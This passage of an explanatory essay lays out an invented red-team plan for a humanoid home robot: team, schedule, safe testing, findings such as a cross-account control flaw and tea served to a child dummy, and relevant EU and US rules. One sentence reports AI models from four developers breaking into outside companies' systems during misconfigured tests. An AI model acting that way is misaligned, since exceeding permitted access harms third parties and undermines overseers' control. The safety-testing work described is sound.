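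That update comes closest to showing what happens when a company releases a product despite a warning, but OpenAI described the dangers, including risks to users' mental health, without estimating how many people the model had hurt. If the harm from a released product is so hard to measure, any estimate of the harm an unreleased one would have caused is mostly guesswork.

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that, judging by later tests, the safeguards it used on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That may well be true, and it is more informative than an assurance without tests. But the company was testing its own safeguards against an attack whose details it already knew.

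As with the military cases, selection is a bigger problem. A company has good reason to announce that it cancelled a launch for safety reasons, and it has to explain itself when millions of people see a product fail. It has much less reason to mention a launch that went ahead over a tester's objection and caused no visible trouble, or one it delayed because of a danger that turned out to be imaginary. The seven launches in the table therefore can't show how often reviewers are right.

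Safeguards and delays also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A hospital's security team may have had to wait for a tool that would have found a flaw in its network before a criminal did. Nobody has counted those losses either, and a company that considered only the harm its reviewers might have prevented would delay too much.

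How much harm a mistake does also depends on whether the company can withdraw the product. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return ChatGPT's users to the old version of GPT-4o. It could not have recalled the downloadable model it postponed in July 2025 once it was released, which was a good reason to test it for longer. A home robot falls between the two. Its manufacturer can replace the software overnight if the robot is online, but a gripper that is too strong stays in the customer's home until someone collects it.

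## A red-team plan for a home robot, and what the law requires

Suppose a company wants to sell a humanoid home assistant. The company, its robot, its test results and its costs are invented. Each choice in the plan draws on evidence from real cases where it exists, but nobody has tried the plan as a whole.

The robot is about as tall as a twelve-year-old and weighs 45 kilograms. It has cameras, microphones, a voice and two arms, and it can tidy up, fetch things and serve drinks. Owners control it by speaking to it or using a phone app. When it gets stuck, an operator in the company's office can look through its cameras and move its arms. The company starts work in January 2027 and hopes to sell 2,000 robots at $20,000 each from September 2028.

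### The charter and the team

The red team's charter is short:

*Before the release decision in August 2028, find out how this robot could injure, frighten or spy on anyone in a home, including visitors. You may challenge any assumption behind it, including the decision to sell it. Send each finding to the chief safety officer and, on the same day, to the chair of the board's safety committee.*

These instructions specify a decision and a date, unlike the vague ones that military red teams have often received. They also let the team question the product itself.

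The chief safety officer does not run the robot programme, and her bonus does not depend on the launch date. She can refuse to approve the release, and she can order corrections, as the official above the US Navy's submarine analysts could. Only the full board can overrule her, and it must write down its reasons. These rules give her only a little independence, because the company has one product and needs it to sell.

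Until a year after launch, the company needs the safety committee's consent to dismiss a red-team member. The disputes over dismissals at Figure AI and OpenAI are unresolved, but anyone who has read about them may hesitate to put a warning in writing.

The team has six members:

- a robotics engineer from outside the programme, who leads it
- a security specialist
- a child safety specialist
- a wheelchair user who employs carers at home
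- a home care worker
- a freelance security researcher with no inside information

The team includes an engineer because only someone who knows the hardware can understand some accidents, such as those the simulated arm caused with the back of its finger. It includes a security specialist because a missing ownership check caused several of the worst flaws in robots already on sale. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity, standards and social effects. A company that recruited all five team members from the main body of this research could easily end up with expertise only in physical safety.

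For its early meetings, the company also invites an employee who already thinks the robot is a mistake, because sincere dissenters did better in experiments than appointed ones.

The threat model includes a stranger on the internet, a former partner who still knows the password, and a curious or careless remote operator. It also includes a grandfather who means no harm but asks for tea while a toddler is playing on the floor.

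| Tester | Access |
|---|---|
| Robotics engineer | All designs, software and incident logs, and six test robots |
| Security specialist | The same, plus several customer accounts and a remote operator's login |
| Child safety specialist, wheelchair user and care worker | A working robot in a mock home, and engineers to answer questions |
| Freelance researcher | One boxed robot, the app and public documents |

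Full access makes up for the months that a determined attacker could spend. The freelance researcher works without it, to show how far a customer could get. She does not see the others' findings until she has handed in her own, so the overlap between her list and theirs gives a rough idea of how much everyone has missed.

### From concept to sale

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Two-week challenge to the concept, before the board commits most of the money |
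| June to September 2027 | Attacks on the app, the online accounts and the remote operators' system |
| January to April 2028 | Physical tests in a mock home, and battery tests |
| May to July 2028 | Attacks on the nearly finished robot, including the freelance researcher's |
| July to mid-August 2028 | Last fixes and retests, and a trial in ten volunteers' homes |
| Late August 2028 | Release decision |
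| After launch | New tests whenever an update changes how the robot moves, sees or takes orders |

The concept challenge consists of a premortem and a key assumptions check, which together take two or three days. The team spends the rest of the fortnight working out what would follow if the weakest assumptions were false.

One assumption is that the robot needs legs. The International Organization for Standardization warns in a draft standard for factory robots that a robot that balances actively could become unstable without power. If a parent pressed the emergency stop while such a robot stood over a toddler, it might fall on the child. A wide base with wheels would prevent this, though the robot could no longer climb stairs. The change costs little in January 2027 but would be expensive once a factory is making legs.

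In this example the board chooses wheels. A real board might well keep the legs, just as the game developers who held premortems kept most of the complexity they had worried about.

The team also looks at the battery. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) notes that some industry standards treat a battery above 1 kilowatt-hour as large, and that a humanoid's may be several times that size. It recommends early design reviews, then tests of what happens when a child bumps the robot, somebody knocks it off a step or a drink spills on it. Exponent sells such tests, but electric scooters and bicycles are a good precedent for them. Many makers did not expect water to get into these products, and it became a leading cause of failures, including fires and explosions.

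The red team attacks the app and the online accounts before the robot is finished, because these attacks do not need working arms. The first checks take only days and test whether one customer can command another's robot, or open its stored video without logging in.

The freelance researcher gets three months, as long as Olivier Laflamme spent on the Unitree G1. The team reports findings as it makes them, and the last few weeks before the release decision are kept for fixes and retests, so that a serious finding doesn't have to delay the launch.

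### Testing without hurting anyone

No child takes part in any test. The team uses child-sized dummies fitted with sensors, along with rubber knives and lukewarm water. One person holds the stop button and does nothing else. The engineers limit the robot's speed and force in the motors, so a mistake by the AI model cannot remove these limits. The wheelchair user and the care worker try a task in person only after the robot has done it repeatedly with dummies, and either can refuse without losing pay. Specialists damage the batteries in a fire-resistant building with nobody inside.

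Safe substitutes can hide a danger, because a rubber knife bends and lukewarm tea does not steam up a camera. So the engineers repeat some trials with a real knife or hot water after everyone has left the room.

Security testers attack only the company's own robots and accounts, on a network with no connection to the internet. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 models from four AI developers broke into outside companies' systems during tests run by one supplier, Irregular, whose test environment was misconfigured. Before each round of testing, someone who did not build the test network checks that it is isolated by trying to reach outside systems from it.

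The ten volunteers are adults who live without children and know that the robot is unfinished. Their homes have things a mock home lacks, such as bad Wi-Fi, dim hallways and visitors who have not read the instructions. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), EU lawmakers wanted to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as machinery, so the company would need to check what conditions apply.

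### Three findings

A finding is critical if it could lead to serious injury or let a stranger control the robot. A finding is high-severity if it could lead to minor injury or a serious loss of privacy.

| | Wrong owner | Hot tea | Hidden operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team demonstrated | A customer's account could move another customer's robot and show its camera feed | Told to "take her the tea", the robot carried an open cup to a child-sized dummy in 7 of 20 trials | A remote operator could start watching without the wheelchair user noticing, because the only warning was a light on top of the robot's head |
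| Severity | Critical | Critical | High |
| Owner | Head of online services | Head of robot behaviour | Head of remote operations |
| Deadline | Ten days | Six weeks | Four weeks |
| Retest | Ten accounts, including a deleted one and a former partner's | 300 trials with new rooms, lighting, wordings and dummies | Ten people, some of them blind or deaf, must notice every session |
| If the retest fails | No sale | No sale with hot drinks enabled | Sale only with remote operation switched off |

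Each finding has one named owner, because weaknesses at the US Air Force bases went unfixed for years when engineers thought somebody else was responsible for them. The owner fixes the weakness, but only the chief safety officer can close the finding, after the red team has retested the repair. The retest is required because an official at one of those bases had reported more fixes than the auditors could find.

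The ownership flaw is the easiest to settle. The security specialist plays a video of somebody else's robot waving at her, and nobody disputes the problem. The engineers add a check to the company's servers within a week. They also turn the attack into an automatic test for every new version.

The wheelchair user discovered the hidden operator. The engineers could see the light while standing and had not thought about anyone sitting down. They added a spoken announcement, a vibration on the owner's phone, and a button that ends the session.

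### The sales team objects

The tea causes more trouble. The launch film shows the robot bringing coffee to a tired mother, and the sales director believes many customers ordered the robot for this reason.

Anyone who disputes a finding must do so in writing within five working days, and must choose whether to challenge the facts, the severity or the remedy. This stops someone who thinks a repair is too expensive from claiming that the problem isn't real.

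The sales director challenges the facts. She writes that the dummy was the only person in the room, so there was no one else "her" could refer to. She adds that rival robots carry drinks, which has no bearing on whether this one is safe.

She has a point about the room. The red team repeats the 20 trials with an adult-sized dummy on the sofa while she watches, and the robot takes the tea to the child three times. With so few trials, the fall from seven to three could be due to chance. Even three in 20 is far too many when the cup could scald a toddler. The chief safety officer adds the new result to the report and leaves the severity at critical.

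The engineers suggest a second program that estimates a person's age from the camera image. The security specialist objects that both programs would use the same camera, so both could fail in poor light. The care worker proposes a cup with a locking lid that a small child cannot open. The lid would work even if the robot mistook the child for her mother, but it would not help if the robot knocked over somebody else's open cup.

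The cup will not be ready until November. The company can postpone the launch or start selling in September with hot drinks disabled and a new film. The sales director asks the board to overrule the chief safety officer and allow hot drinks from the start, with a warning in the manual. The board refuses, and the robot goes on sale with hot drinks disabled.

The plan could not have forced the board to refuse. If the board had sided with the sales director, an investigator could have learned from its written reasons who knew about the danger and who accepted it, but someone might still have been burned. The right to object is still worth having because red teams make mistakes, and here the objection led to a fairer test.

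### Cost, small makers and shared teams

Public figures for the cost of such a review are hard to find, so these numbers are guesses. The robotics engineer works on it for 20 months, the security specialist for eight, the child safety specialist and the freelance researcher for three each, and the wheelchair user and care worker for two each. That makes 38 months of work, which costs $570,000 at $15,000 a month. The mock home, dummies and test robots add $230,000, for a total of $800,000.

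Spread over 2,000 robots, this is $400 each, or 2% of the price. A company that sold only 200 would pay $4,000 each, or 20% of the price, and would probably cut the tests.

A small maker can start with the quickest parts of the plan. A premortem takes an afternoon, and trying to command a second robot from the wrong account takes less time than that. The maker can also reduce the testing needed by selling a simpler robot. A robot that cannot lift anything hot, sharp or heavy and has no remote operators needs far fewer tests. Selling only to adults who live without children reduces the testing less, because children may still visit their homes.

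Combining the work with ordinary software testing may save money too. *AI Red Teaming*, which Spring and Bawa wrote for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that companies should not build a separate process for AI when software testers have four decades of experience. It cites the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that contained no AI. The machine's software sometimes carried out operations in the wrong order, which led to several deaths. A home robot could have a similar fault if a command to stop arrived just after a command to lift. But testers who check whether a product is fit for its purpose usually take the purpose as given, so their work would not replace the concept challenge.

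Several small makers could share the cost of a team, as Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020. Avin, Belfield and colleagues added in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) that an independent team could do the testing, partly because competitors who cooperate directly may run into competition law. If five companies each sold 200 robots and shared a mock home and a permanent team costing $1.5 million in total, each would pay $300,000, or $1,500 a robot.

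A shared team would also learn from each robot what to try on the next, though it might miss the same flaw in all five. Its members might go easy on clients they hoped to keep, so the makers could pay into a common fund that assigns the testers, so that no company picks its own.

EU law offers small companies some help that may come too late for this robot. By August 2027, every member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision. Small companies get priority in any sandbox that the EU's AI Office sets up. But the sandbox rules apply to machinery only once the EU has written its AI requirements into machinery law, which could take until August 2028.

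### When a passed review misleads

A parent who reads "independently red-teamed" on the box may leave a toddler alone with the robot. If enough parents did so, the review could cause more accidents than it prevented. There seems to be no study of whether this happens with home robots, but the worry is reasonable because passing a review sounds like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

The red team's report therefore lists what nobody tested, such as a house with a large dog or a year of daily use, and names the software version. In the RedVLA tests, more capable robots were generally easier to lead into dangerous behaviour, so approval lapses when an update changes how the robot moves, senses its surroundings or follows instructions.

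The company also agrees not to mention the review in its advertising, which gives it one less reason to pay for one. A sensible compromise might let it publish the whole report, including the failures, but not advertise with a badge.

The objection applies much more to the pass than to the findings. The ownership check protects every customer from that attack, even if they all trust the rest of the robot too much.

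### What the rules demand

Most of the main rules that would apply to the invented company require it to assess risks, but none requires it to appoint a red team. The clearest legal requirement to test a system by attacking it applies to developers of the most advanced AI models.

| Rule | Applies to the home robot? | Date | Attack or risk assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No, only to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Attack, though people need not carry it out |
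| EU code of practice for such models | No | Published in July 2025 | Attack among several methods, and usually outside evaluators |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Probably | 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment |
| AI requirements to be added to it | Probably | By 2 August 2028 | Not yet written |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | In stages from 2026 and 2027 | Risk assessment and security tests, by methods the maker chooses |
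| ISO 13482 | Yes, as a voluntary standard | 2014 edition in force, new one awaiting approval | Risk assessment |
| ISO 25785-1 | No, industrial workplaces only | Draft | Safety requirements, no red team |
| US voluntary framework | No, it concerns AI models | June 2026 | Government access before release |

The AI Act's *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) makes providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk responsible for "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". These models are capable enough to affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. Automated attacks could presumably meet this requirement, so even here the law does not clearly demand human attackers.

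The code of practice lets those providers show that they comply. It requires independent outside evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A provider may do without them if it can show that its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it cannot find anyone qualified. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the models, not to the systems that other companies build with them. If the robot company buys such a model, the provider has to test the model's answers, but Article 55 does not require anyone to test what happens when the model controls an arm.

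Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It may not have enough staff to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

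The Machinery Regulation matters more to a robot maker. It exempts some household appliances that other EU safety laws cover, so the maker would first need advice on whether a humanoid servant is exempt. If the regulation applies, the maker must assess the robot's risks and meet new requirements on cybersecurity and autonomous mobile machines, which the French safety institute INRS (2025) lists among the main changes.

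In July 2026 the EU changed how this law fits with the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the change is meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

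The home robot is due to go on sale a month after that deadline, so its designers have to plan for requirements that nobody has published. The AI Act's own version of these requirements covers risk management, testing and resistance to attack, but does not require a red team.

The new definition of a safety component could cover more of the robot than its makers expect. A program that exists only for convenience does not perform a safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger somebody's health. The software that chooses who gets the tea could meet that definition, although its legal classification as high-risk also depends on whether the robot needs an outside assessment.

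The AI Act also lets companies keep selling a high-risk system after the new rules start if they sold the first unit before then and have not significantly changed the design since. If the Commission gave machinery the same exception, the company could avoid the new requirements by selling a single robot on 1 August 2028. It would then have a strong reason to rush the last month of tests.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a network. According to the trade magazine The Agility Effect, from 2026 component makers must tell machine builders about incidents and attacks. From 2027 the builders must inform users and the authorities, for five years. The Act also requires regular security tests, which ought to catch a missing ownership check but would be much less likely to reveal that a wheelchair user cannot see a warning light.

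Standards could tell a company how to test. The current edition of ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) covers "mobile servant" robots, but it is 12 years old, and the new edition was awaiting final approval in September 2026. That month, according to a guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), none of the five ISO texts it checked for humanoid and legged robots had been published.

The update covers identifying hazards and assessing risks in different situations, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to a digest of IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a problem. Two makers could both follow the standard but test quite different things, so a buyer would have no way to compare their robots.

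ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that balance actively, but only in workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. Its draft refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. If the board had kept the robot's legs, the company could have used ideas from ISO 25785-1 but could not have claimed to meet it.

In the United States, by contrast, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The firmer rule for robots concerns where they are made. In July the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids, to its list of unacceptable security risks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). New models on the list cannot get the authorisation they generally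 need for sale in the country. The listing does not require American companies to test their robots, and a foreign company could still be refused after carrying out every test in the plan.
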